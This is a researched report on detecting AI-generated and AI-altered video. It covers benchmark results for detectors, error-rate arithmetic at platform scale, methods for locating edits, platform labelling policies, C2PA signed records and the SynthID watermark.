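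Ma and colleagues also found that the best generator to train on was different for each of the three detectors they examined, and that clips from generators with better-looking output were not always harder to detect. A developer therefore cannot rely on training with the newest and most realistic clips to make a detector recognise the rest. AIGVDBench also left out Veo 3 and Sora 2, so its scores for commercial systems come from an easier set of clips than RA-Bench's.

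*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed that detectors trained on old data can do badly on AI-generated video. The test set, published in September, has 271 real videos of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience, and 2,420 AI-generated versions from seven generators. All of the clips last five seconds and have the same size and type of compression. The nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of face swaps and other face edits. Their AUCs were 76–94% on a newer set of altered faces, but 44–70% on DF26.

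Effort's AUC was 44% on DF26 and 14% on clips from xAI's generator Grok Imagine. An AUC of 14% means that when a fake was paired with a real recording, Effort scored the fake as more genuine about 86% of the time. The same design did best on commercial generators in AIGVDBench, where it was trained on generated video instead of face swaps.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the strongest of the nine detectors, GenD-PE, on 71 clips of official statements, all generated by the open-source HunyuanVideo 1.5. They tested it on the other two kinds of scene. Its AUC rose from 67% to 97% on Grok Imagine, from 77% to 96% on Veo 3.1 and from 88% to 93% on Wan 2.6, but stayed at about 70% on Kling 3.0.

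A detector can improve a great deal with very little new training material, and some of the worst scores reflect outdated training more than a basic limit on detection. But the gain depended on a lucky choice of which video generator supplied the training clips. With clips from Wan 2.2 instead, the average score hardly changed, and with clips from LTX it fell.

A test is also harder when the real and generated clips have matching content. In RA-Bench, a real clip and its generated counterparts show the same place in the same light, so the detector cannot use the subject or the style of filming to tell them apart.

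Detectors may also rely on visible watermarks. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) collected 3,000 real videos and 3,500 AI-generated ones from Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Kling and Open-Sora 2, and trained ten detectors on real videos without watermarks and AI videos with them. When they used editing software to erase the watermarks from the AI test videos and fill in the background, every detector caught fewer of them, with recall falling by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

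To check whether the repainting itself had confused the detectors, Wang and colleagues repainted a patch of the same size that contained no watermark. This changed the results by no more than two points, so most of the drop came from losing the watermark. The drop was 11–14 points for Sora 2, whose watermark is prominent, and 3–6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2.

The researchers also ran the reverse test, adding a copy of Sora 2's watermark to real videos. Nine of the ten detectors then wrongly flagged more of them, although for one of the nine the increase was too small to be reliable. The most accurate detector, DuB3D-FF, wrongly flagged about 22% of real videos, up from about 14%. Someone who wanted to discredit genuine footage could exploit this by reposting it with a fake watermark.

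Training on videos with altered watermarks recovered three to four points in each test, but watermarks explain only part of the problem. The best detector in *RobustSora* was right just 82% of the time with the watermarks intact, and RA-Bench's low scores must have other causes.

### Newer detectors and unseen generators

Researchers who work on detection can reply that RA-Bench tested old software. Some newer detectors do much better on generators they weren't trained on. Zhou and colleagues trained one such detector to depend less on the traits of particular generators. The ten generators used in its training date mostly from 2023 and 2024. In results from October 2026, the detector averaged 93.9% accuracy on 29 other groups of clips.

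Some of those groups came from generators related to the ones used in training. On the 18 that did not, accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best existing detector. Accuracy was 95.2% on Veo 3, which came out long after most of the training generators. Recompressing clips from five of the groups left the AUC at about 88–90%.

The detector's accuracy on Sora 2 was 75.2%, far below its average. Based on Zhou and colleagues' scores, and assuming about as many real clips as fake ones, it caught only about half of the Sora 2 clips and wrongly flagged about 2% of real ones. One popular new generator can therefore double or triple the errors of a detector that looks reliable on average, and a platform would not know until somebody collected and labelled enough clips to check.

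Clips altered to evade detection are harder still to catch. When the researchers altered clips to mislead this detector, its F1 score fell to between 50% and 58%, compared with an average of 92.6% on clips without these changes. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The attacks used knowledge of the detector's internal calculations, which an outsider would not normally have for a platform's own software. But the attackers only had to make small changes to an existing video, not create a new one.

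Zhou and colleagues took all their real videos from one collection, so their test has the same weakness as the one in *EA-Swin*. Liang and colleagues tested neither detector on RA-Bench. The newer results are good evidence that a detector can recognise many unfamiliar generators, but they do not show that it can tell a generated video of a flood from a real one that begins with the same frame. None of these studies tested YouTube's detector, and YouTube may have far more training data than academic researchers do.

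### What the error rates mean for a million uploads

How far a platform can trust a flag also depends on how much AI video people upload. If p is the share of uploads that are AI-generated, r is the detector's recall and f is its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = (p × r) ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose people upload a million videos. The first detector below has roughly the error rates *EA-Swin* reports, with the false positive rate rounded up to 2%. The second has the average error rates of the seven older detectors on RA-Bench's commercial clips.

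| Detector | AI share of uploads | AI videos flagged | Real videos flagged | AI videos missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 96.5%, false positives 2% | 20% | 193,000 | 16,000 | 7,000 | 92% |
| Recall 96.5%, false positives 2% | 1% | 9,650 | 19,800 | 350 | 33% |
| Recall 4.4%, false positives 5% | 20% | 8,800 | 40,000 | 191,200 | 18% |
| Recall 4.4%, false positives 5% | 1% | 440 | 49,500 | 9,560 | 0.9% |

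The top two rows apply the first detector to two different mixes of videos. If 200,000 of the million videos are AI-generated, more than nine in ten of its flags are correct. If only 10,000 are, two-thirds of its flags are wrong, because there are 990,000 real videos it can wrongly flag. Most of its flags are correct only when more than about 2% of uploads are AI-generated. Even with a published error rate, outsiders cannot work out how far to trust a flag without knowing what share of uploads is AI-generated.

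In either case, the second detector does slightly worse than choosing videos at random. When 20% of uploads are AI-generated, only 18% of the videos it flags are AI-generated.

Real uploads also vary much more than the real clips in any of these tests. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that switching to a new collection of real clips could triple a detector's false positive rate. At triple its rate, the first detector would wrongly flag 48,000 videos in the 20% case instead of 16,000.

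YouTube receives 20 million uploads a day. If a fifth of them were AI-generated, a detector with a false positive rate of even 2% would flag 320,000 real videos every day, which is probably too many for decisions about pay. For 99 of every 100 flags to be correct with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.24%, roughly an eighth as high.

A platform could instead have people check the flagged videos, but this would be expensive. In the 20% case, the first detector flags 209,000 of every million uploads. At 30 seconds each, reviewing YouTube's daily flags would take about 35,000 hours, or more than 4,300 people working eight-hour days. Checking only videos that are spreading quickly or about to earn money would be more practical, since most uploads get few views and a mistake about them does little damage.

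## Real footage altered with AI

Most tests of detection software use clips made entirely by AI. Altered footage gives a detector less evidence because a camera recorded most of it.

### The main kinds of alteration

| Edit | What AI makes | What stays real |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | The face | Body, movement, background and usually the voice |
| New speech | The voice and the mouth | The rest of the face, the body and the background |
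| Object added or removed | One area of the picture | Everything around that area |
| Invented segment | The whole picture for a few seconds | The footage before and after |
| Photograph set in motion | Every frame after the first | The opening picture |
| Sharpening or upscaling | Fine detail everywhere | The events, their order and the sound |

Face-swapping software finds the face in each frame, generates a new one with another person's features but the same pose and expression, and blends it in. Lip-sync software redraws only the mouth to fit new speech, often in a cloned voice. Full Fact's *Deepfake videos show BBC presenters promoting alleged Elon Musk investment project* describes how someone used AI and cloned voices to alter genuine footage of two newsreaders.

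To remove an object, an editor marks its outline in every frame, and a model fills the hole with invented background, a step called inpainting. To add an object, a model draws it into a chosen area. *DuoEdit* (2026), a paper from November, describes an editing model that learns only these two operations and uses them together to make other changes, such as replacing one object with another.

A generator can invent a segment of video by taking the real frames on either side of a gap and making up the action between them. Sharpening is an unusual kind of alteration because it changes almost every pixel even though nobody means to change the scene.

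### Why small edits are hard to find

Suppose a detector scores each second of a one-minute video from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious footage. The real seconds score 0.2 on average, and two edited seconds score 0.9. The average for the whole video is 0.22, barely above the 0.2 of an unedited one. The same thing happens when scores are averaged across a frame, because an edited object may cover only 2% of the picture.

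Many detectors also look at only a few frames. One that spaces 16 frames evenly through a minute of video examines a frame every 3.75 seconds, so it has a 47% chance of missing a two-second edit. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Forensics of Manipulated Segments in Untrimmed Long Videos* that developers usually train detectors on clips that are either wholly real or wholly fake, so the detectors learn little about the joins between real and fake footage.

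Some detectors have more trouble with partly altered video than with fully generated video. *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven existing detectors on 25,000 fully or partly fake clips and 16,000 real ones. One of them, DeMamba, gave fully generated clips an average score of 38%, real clips 19% and clips with an object removed only 9%, where a higher score means more likely fake. It therefore rated the edited clips as more genuine than the real ones. But C2P-CLIP, a detector built on OpenAI's image model CLIP, did better on partial edits (41%) than on fully generated clips (16%), and gave face swaps 100%.

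The clips with removed objects ran at six frames a second and the real ones at about 28. DeMamba compares frames over time, so the difference in frame rate may partly explain its low score on the edited clips. Brison and colleagues also tested people, and their abstract reports a drop in accuracy of over 30% on partial edits. In their results table, people identified 70.0% of partial edits and 76.6% of full fakes, a much smaller gap.

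*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, recommends that tests record when each edit starts and ends. It also recommends reporting results separately for altered faces, partial edits and fully generated scenes, since an average across all three can hide a complete failure on one.

### Locating the edit

Instead of giving one verdict on a clip, software can judge each small area by how well it fits its surroundings. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VICA*, take 16 frames and divide them into 4,608 blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. They hide some of the blocks and use V-JEPA 2.1, a video model from Meta, to predict the hidden ones from those still visible. A second pass hides the other blocks, which gives a prediction for every one. For block n at time step t, the difference is

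S(t, n) = P(t, n) − Y(t, n)

where P is the predicted block and Y the actual one, each expressed as a list of 1,408 numbers. The software also compares each prediction with the block in the same place at a neighbouring time step, which helps to expose odd movement. Real footage can be hard to predict too, so a large difference proves nothing by itself. A small network learns from examples which differences go with edits.

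Lin and colleagues trained this network on clips edited with two inpainting methods and tested it on eight, six of which it had not seen in training. On average, the blocks it correctly marked as edited made up 72.7% of all the blocks that were either marked or edited. Marking 84 blocks of a 100-block edit, plus 16 untouched ones, would give about this result. The best earlier method reached 68.7%, and two others stayed below 15%. When the researchers used the same Meta model without hiding any blocks, the overlap was 64.8%.

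The software wrongly marked 0.39% of the blocks in untouched videos. That is about 18 blocks in every 16 frames, so the share of real videos with at least one false alarm could be higher than 0.39%. In the examples the researchers show, the errors fall mostly in plain areas such as sky and water. A platform would have to decide how many marked blocks, and how close together, should count as an edit.

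A second test used clips edited with three research methods published between 2020 and 2022. The overlap was 73.8%, one point higher than the best rival's. Editing tools have improved since then, so the result may not hold for a tool like the one in *DuoEdit*.

Feng and colleagues also tried to detect when in a video the edits occur. They built a collection of 12,472 videos, lasting from two seconds to about two minutes, in which AI generated about eight of the 88 hours of footage. For many of the edits, a language model described a false event, and a video generator produced footage of it using real frames from the start or both ends of the segment being replaced. In other videos, AI replaced or removed a single object. Six people checked that the joins looked smooth.

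The MSLoc software scans a video in two-second windows. It classifies each window as real, AI-generated, a change from real to AI, or a change from AI to real, then joins neighbouring suspicious windows. A language model then closely examines the start and end of each suspicious stretch, adjusts the times and generates an explanation of the result. This second step cannot recover edits that the first scan misses.

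The researchers divided the videos into hundredths of a second and computed an F1 score from the verdicts on them. MSLoc scored 70.1% on edits by tools it had trained on, 67.0% on edits by other tools and 55.0% on a different collection of footage. On the first set of edits, D3 scored 34.6% without further training and BusterX++ scored 8.3%. Flagging every moment of every video would have scored higher than BusterX++, at about 18%, because AI made about a tenth of the test footage.

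Irrelevant footage makes altered sections harder to find. After training on the collection, Trace, a language model that locates events in video, scored 42.0% when it received frames spread across the whole video and 69.0% when MSLoc's first stage had already picked out the suspicious stretches.

Finding one altered frame in a video is easier than finding all of them. In *MARS* (2026), researchers inserted 16 or 32 frames with altered faces into real clips, making 3,360 clips of 64 frames each. The frame their detector scored as most suspicious was an altered one 93.3% of the time, against 37.5% by chance, but ranking all the altered frames above the real ones proved harder. One frame may be enough for a fact-checker. However, every clip has a most suspicious frame, even an unedited one, so this result does not show how well the detector can tell edited clips from real ones.

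### Clips built around real pictures

RA-Bench, the test based on crisis footage, shows how real pictures affect detection even when AI makes nearly all the frames. Liang and colleagues made the same 1,830 scenes in three ways with one generator, Wan 2.2: from text alone, from text plus the real first frame, and from text plus the real first and last frames.

Skyra and BusterX++, language models trained to detect AI video, caught fewer generated clips when the generator was given more real frames. Their average recall was 70.5% on clips generated from text alone, 42.7% with a real first frame and 28.3% with real first and last frames. With frame numbers instead of timestamps, one version of Skyra caught 95% of the text-only clips but wrongly flagged 45% of real ones. It caught 46% of the clips generated with both real frames, about the same rate at which it flagged real clips.

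The seven older detectors moved in both directions. The table gives their AUCs, where 50% is guessing.

| Detector | Text alone | Real first frame | Real first and last frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 15.9% | 35.5% | 40.5% |
| NPR | 30.7% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| UnivFD | 16.3% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| ForgeLens | 24.2% | 60.0% | 44.8% |
| DeCoF | 66.6% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| D3 | 20.2% | 55.4% | 29.8% |
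| ReStraV | 59.6% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| Average | 33.4% | 50.9% | 44.6% |

The rise in the average from 33.4% to 50.9% is not a real improvement, because five of the detectors usually rated clips generated from text alone as more genuine than real ones. When the generated clips started from a real frame, those detectors' scores moved closer to chance or slightly above it.

Clips that stayed closer to the starting picture were also harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro to detect. Liang and colleagues scored all their generated clips on how closely they preserved the subject and background of the first frame. After allowing for differences between generators, Gemini's recall was about 14 percentage points lower for a clip at the 75th percentile of this score than for one at the 25th. Someone who starts with a genuine photograph of an event may therefore get a clip that is more believable and less likely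 to be caught.

### How much editing makes a video "AI"

In June 2025 viewers noticed that faces and hair in some YouTube Shorts looked unnaturally clean. The musician Rhett Shull, whose channel was affected, published a video about it in August. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) reported that YouTube had been processing some Shorts after upload without telling their creators. Rene Ritchie, who represents the company to creators, called it an experiment with "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise. He said it involved no generative AI or upscaling and resembled what a smartphone does while recording, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing*.

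Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that machine learning is a branch of AI. Both men have a point, since Ritchie was using "AI" to mean recent generative models and Woolley was using it as computer scientists do. Shull's complaint, which did not depend on the definition, was that viewers would take the altered clips for AI-generated ones and trust the creators less. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* reported that YouTube then said it was building a way to opt out.

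Sharpening can also change what an image shows. In January 2026 someone used AI to enhance a blurry frame from a genuine video of Alex Pretti's killing in Minneapolis. In the new picture an agent had no head or hands, and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). The picture spread on Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads, and Senator Dick Durbin showed it in a speech on the Senate floor, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026).

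Such errors come from how the software works. Many different sharp pictures would look the same once blurred, so the software has to choose a likely one. If it makes a picture four times as wide and four times as tall, it supplies 15 of every 16 pixels. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, noted that the invented details looked crisp where the original was blurry, which makes them easy to mistake for evidence.

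Meta at first labelled too much. In May 2024 it began putting a "Made with AI" label on its platforms, and found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The former White House photographer Pete Souza complained that one of his real photographs had been labelled, and suspected that his use of Adobe Photoshop was the cause, The Jerusalem Post reported. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. The new label was less misleading, but it covered both retouched photographs and AI-generated ones, so viewers had to click to learn more.

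YouTube's disclosure rules depend mainly on what a viewer might wrongly believe. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts minor edits, meaning those that are mainly aesthetic and could not mislead people about what happened. Its examples include beauty filters, background blur, a clone of the uploader's own voice, and a backdrop that AI generates or extends to simulate a moving car. Uploaders must disclose realistic changes to footage of a real event or place, and any edit that makes a real person appear to say something they did not. The car scene could therefore be mostly AI and need no disclosure, while a small edit to a politician's mouth that changes what they appear to say would need it.

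YouTube's list of minor edits also includes sharpening, upscaling and repair. This is reasonable for most home videos, but sharpening footage of a shooting could produce errors like those in the Pretti picture. YouTube's general test would then require disclosure, because the result misleads people about what happened, but an uploader who relies on the list might never check. Software that locates edits could show which area had changed, but a person would still have to judge whether the change mattered. A method like VICA, which compares each area with its surroundings, would probably struggle even to locate the change, because sharpening alters the surroundings too.

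## Watermarks and signed records of origin

Marking clips when they are generated or recorded could replace much of the guesswork in detection. Content Credentials are a signed record stored with the file, while a hidden watermark is a faint signal in the picture itself. The record can hold far more information, but the watermark is harder to lose by accident.

### How Content Credentials work

Suppose a generator has just finished a clip. C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, explains how the generator's software then builds the record:

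1. The software lists statements about the file, such as which tool made it, when, and that the tool was an AI system.
2. It computes a hash of the clip, a number of fixed length that depends on the file's contents. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a clip of any length into 256 binary digits. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and finding another clip with the same one is practically impossible.
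3. It adds the hash to the statements and signs them all with a private key, a secret number that only the company should hold.
4. It stores the signed record in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer and contains a matching public key.

An app that checks the record computes the clip's hash again and compares it with the one in the record. If they differ, the clip has changed since the company signed it. The app then uses the public key to test the signature, a test that fails if anyone has altered the record's statements. Finally, it checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers, because anybody can create a key and sign a false record. If all three checks succeed, the app can show the viewer what the record contains. For a Sora clip described in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the record included the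 phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

An editing program that supports the standard signs a new record for the edited file and lists the original as an "ingredient", so a finished video can carry a history of the files it came from. But the new file doesn't usually contain the original clip, so a later app cannot check the original's hash again. It has to rely on the editing program's note that the original passed the checks when someone imported it.

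Uploading causes the most trouble for signed records. Platforms compress each video into several sizes, and each compressed copy has a different hash from the original even if it looks identical. A platform could check the record on upload and sign a new one for its own copy, but all eight platforms that *The Washington Post* tested in October 2025 dropped the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots also lose it.

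A company can guard against the loss of a record by keeping a copy online and hiding an identifying number in the picture as a watermark, which an app can use to fetch the copy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, recommends this combination. Another way to recover a lost record is to search a database for videos that look similar. The study recommends this method only for human investigators, because it can produce false matches and storing measurements of every frame is expensive.

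### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that a particular signer vouched for the record and that nobody has since changed the parts it protects. It does not show that the clip is true. Someone can stage a robbery in front of a camera that signs its recordings, and a news organisation can sign footage that it has misunderstood. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out that checking a signature also cannot reveal unrecorded events, such as an edit made in a program that does not support the standard.

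Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the standard also does not fully meet its narrower aims. They analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested apps that check the records. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency.

The Nikon Z6 III camera can sign its pictures. Adam Horshack showed that it could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still marked the image's signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The standard makes checking for revocation optional.

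The researchers also found that someone could replace the date attached to a signature without the apps detecting the change. Other records failed even though nobody had altered the files. One picture, which Arizona's Secretary of State had signed in a pilot project, passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, is meant to let people check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp.

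Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They attribute the faults to the rules for using the underlying cryptography and to the checking apps, both of which are fixable. The cryptography itself is well tested. Version 2.3 of the specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone include some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

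These faults matter less for AI labels than for proof that footage is real, because few people would forge a record saying that their own clip is AI-generated. Someone could, however, put a false AI mark on a copy of genuine footage. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, a term they also use for making AI content look authentic.

### SynthID: a hidden signal in every frame

Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023. By May 2026 the company had used it on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The video version hides a signal in the pixels of every frame (Google DeepMind, 2024). A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second therefore has 360 marked frames, and a trimmed clip still has many of them.

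Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the image version in detail. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes across a finished picture, and another, the decoder, scores how likely any picture is to contain the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark for all its generators and offer it to other companies.

The developers train the networks together. The encoder marks a picture, the software distorts it at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. Simplified, the aim is to

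minimise the average of [ error on T(f(x)) + error on T(x) ], while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked one, T is a random distortion, d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark more likely to survive distortion but easier to see. Storing more information in the mark makes it harder to recover. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture, and the decoder can use them to identify whose generator made the picture.

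To turn the decoder's score into a verdict, the software compares it with the scores of files known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked files that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked files)

If four of 9,999 unmarked files score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05%. With a limit of 0.1%, the software would report a watermark. It can also compare the score with those of files known to be marked, and give no verdict if the score would be unremarkable in both groups.

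The false positive rate can be this low because Google designed the signal that the decoder looks for. If a fifth of YouTube's uploads were AI-generated, a rate of 0.1% would produce 16,000 false alarms a day, compared with 320,000 from a detector with a 2% rate.

### Compression and cropping

Gowal and colleagues tested the SynthID-O watermark on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday change, including cropping, compression, colour filters and added text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each change varied at random. At the most severe settings it found 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the best competing method. When several severe changes were combined, it found 98.06%.

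These results are excellent, but they come from Google's own researchers and are for still pictures. Video is harder because compression rounds off small differences between neighbouring frames, which can erase a faint watermark. *Pixel Seal* (2025), which introduces another watermark, compared several methods and found that all of them lost more of their hidden information to video compression than to picture compression. The losses were worst when the researchers also cropped the frames and changed their brightness.

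*Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) presents a watermark that survived moderate compression on all three test clips, as well as a change from 30 to 24 frames a second. With heavier compression, the software could verify it on only one clip. Cropping defeated the default version because the decoder could no longer locate the signal in the frame. A second version, which fixes the signal to positions in the frame, survived cropping to 90% on all three clips and to 80% on two. The default version doesn't fix the signal this way because doing so makes the watermark less able to survive changes over time.

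Three clips are a tiny sample, and neither study shows how SynthID behaves on video. Google DeepMind says it designed the video watermark to survive cropping, filters, compression and changes of frame rate, but outsiders have published little to confirm this. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) calls the independent evidence on video watermarks thin and notes that the main benchmark uses only AI-generated clips. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) warned that SynthID's detector could struggle with heavily compressed or substantially altered files.

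In July 2026, Google's SynthID watermark helped expose a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The watermark had survived screenshots and reposting across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The case is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often watermarks survive, because when a fake loses its watermark, nobody learns that it had one.

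Software that reads watermarks can also fail when the mark is intact. That same month, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave contradictory answers about whether one video had a SynthID watermark. When users asked about a later file in a conversation, Gemini seemed to repeat its result for the first one. By 16 July, Google said it had fixed the fault.

Determined people can also remove marks of every kind, and Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat even the best hidden watermarks.

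### Generators without marks and readers for one company

A watermark or signed record is useful only if the generator adds one. In October 2025, the version of Sora that OpenAI offered to developers added neither its visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to *The Washington Post*. Some paying subscribers could also download clips without the visible watermark. OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, but for images, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

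Models that anyone can download are the largest gap. Their developers can include a marking step, and Google has worked with the chip company NVIDIA to watermark video from NVIDIA's Cosmos models. But a person who runs a model on their own computer can leave that step out.

If AI alters only part of a video, such as a face or one corner of the frame, the watermark may cover only that area or a few seconds of the clip. Gowal and colleagues list such partial watermarks among the problems that still need work.

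Most companies' checking tools also recognise only that company's own output. The table lists the tools open to the public, mostly as the EBU described them after the summer of 2026.

| Company running the tool | Whose AI content it recognises | Does it check video? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Four companies', including its own, by October 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its own | No, only images and sound |
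| Meta | Its own | Yes, up to 50 MB |
| ByteDance | Its own, including TikTok's and CapCut's | Yes, up to 100 MB |

Google's SynthID Detector has the broadest coverage. On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that anyone could use it to check for content from Google and its partners. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that it would "soon" work with Apple's models too. The tool still cannot recognise marks from Meta or ByteDance. Finding no mark therefore does not show that a person made the file, as Rijo (2026) stressed in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The file could come from a generator that the tool doesn't cover or one that adds no mark.

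Even with a common standard, a platform may not be able to read every company's records. OpenAI and Google both attach Content Credentials, but they use different versions of the specification, and in March 2026 Pinterest could read only OpenAI's, according to IPTC.

The losses at each stage multiply:

share of AI clips with a label = share marked × share of marks that survive upload × share of surviving marks that the platform reads and shows

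Suppose generators mark 70% of AI clips, 80% of the marks survive upload, and platforms read and show 90% of those. Of 1,000 AI clips, 700 start with a mark, 560 still have one after upload, and 504 get a label. About half the clips would be labelled, even though each stage works most of the time. The total would rise only to 560 if platforms read and showed every surviving mark, but to 720 if every generator added one.

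Deceptive clips would be labeled less often, because their makers can choose a generator that adds no mark. If only 20% of them started with a mark, 144 in 1,000 would get a label.

Viewers could also learn a little from a missing label. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-generated and no real video is labelled by mistake. At the rates above, about 101 of the AI videos would have a label, leaving 99 among the 899 unlabelled videos. An unlabelled video would then have an 11% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for any video in the feed.

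### Signing real footage

Cameras can use the same kind of record to mark footage as real. Young and colleagues list the Leica M11-P, Nikon Z6 III, Canon EOS R1 and Canon EOS R5 Mark II among the cameras that support Content Credentials, but some cameras support them only for photographs. Sony's PXW-Z300 camcorder, released in 2025, signs video for news crews. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to sign photographs in its built-in camera app, and in May 2026 Google said it would add video signing to the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks. Samsung's recent Galaxy phones were also due to mark video "soon", according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling*. These models make up a small share of the phones people film with. From 2028, California's law will require makers of new recording devices for sale in the state to offer signing.

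The private key is stored in a camera that its owner controls, so a signature is only as trustworthy as the camera is secure. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary camera with no internet connection cannot provide high-confidence records. They want manufacturers to keep keys in a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that other software cannot read. Since version 2.3, the standard has let certificates state how secure the signing device is. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10's camera app has the highest rating so far, Assurance Level 2. If checking apps showed that rating, viewers could place less trust in recordings from weakly protected cameras.

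A missing signature is almost no evidence that a video is AI-generated. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated, and that 2% of the 800 real videos and none of the AI-generated ones reach viewers with a valid signature. That leaves 784 real and 200 AI-generated videos unsigned, so an unsigned video has a 20.3% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for all videos.

If 90% of the 800 real videos kept a signature, only 80 would lack one, and 71% of unsigned videos would be AI-generated. A missing signature would then be good grounds for suspicion. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. It says the standard is optional and that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely on whether it has credentials.

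### Privacy

A record of where a video came from may also reveal who filmed it. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* on a study describing privacy risks in the standard for these records, as Google was bringing the standard to the Pixel 10. Someone filming police violence might want to prove that the footage is genuine without giving their name, their location or a way to trace the phone.

C2PA's core specification does not require a record to identify a person, although extensions allow people to add that information. C2PA also says that a human rights group could remove details about a witness from the record before publishing the footage. Certificates could also identify people. If a phone signed everything with the same certificate, someone could connect an anonymous clip with the owner's other posts. According to Lynch and Hanna, Google designed the Pixel 10's certificates so that nobody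 can link pictures to one another or to the person who took them.

Some of the standard's security problems come from its efforts to protect privacy. C2PA allows a file to have areas that the signature does not cover, so that people can later remove details such as location. The Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in such an area. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of the phone's photographs, and a checking app displayed the false location without a warning.

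Similarly, C2PA made the check for revoked certificates optional because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could protect privacy without either compromise in security. They suggest using additional signatures to record what someone has removed, and publishing complete lists of revoked certificates, which apps could consult without revealing which certificate they are checking.

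### The dispute over "general-purpose AI detectability"

Paul Friedl criticizes the EU's AI Act on Verfassungsblog, calling the Act's premise "general-purpose AI detectability", the idea that one technical fix can work against every kind of deception.

Friedl describes a "detection dilemma", in which a checking tool becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. The EU's code of practice provides for limiting tools that check text to verified users, but opens those for images, sound and video to everyone. Friedl thinks this is the wrong way round, because people who want to deceive have most to gain from realistic pictures and sound. He also wants platforms to do more of the work, as they do in China and India.

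Friedl approves of the code's demand for two layers of marks and its requirement that companies keep testing them and forbid users to remove them. But he objects that the code treats detectors that work without marks as optional.

Google has defended a general watermarking system, presenting SynthID and its partnerships with other AI companies as a way to promote trust across platforms (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Gowal and colleagues give a technical reason for wanting few types of watermark. Each type needs its own detector, and they expect companies to check most of what people share online, so every extra detector adds computation.

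Companies can also limit public access. Google's detector bars bulk queries, according to Rijo, which makes repeated testing harder. Young and colleagues recommend further safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens a watermark reader to the public. These measures reduce but do not remove the risk Friedl describes, since someone with one important fake may need only a few checks.

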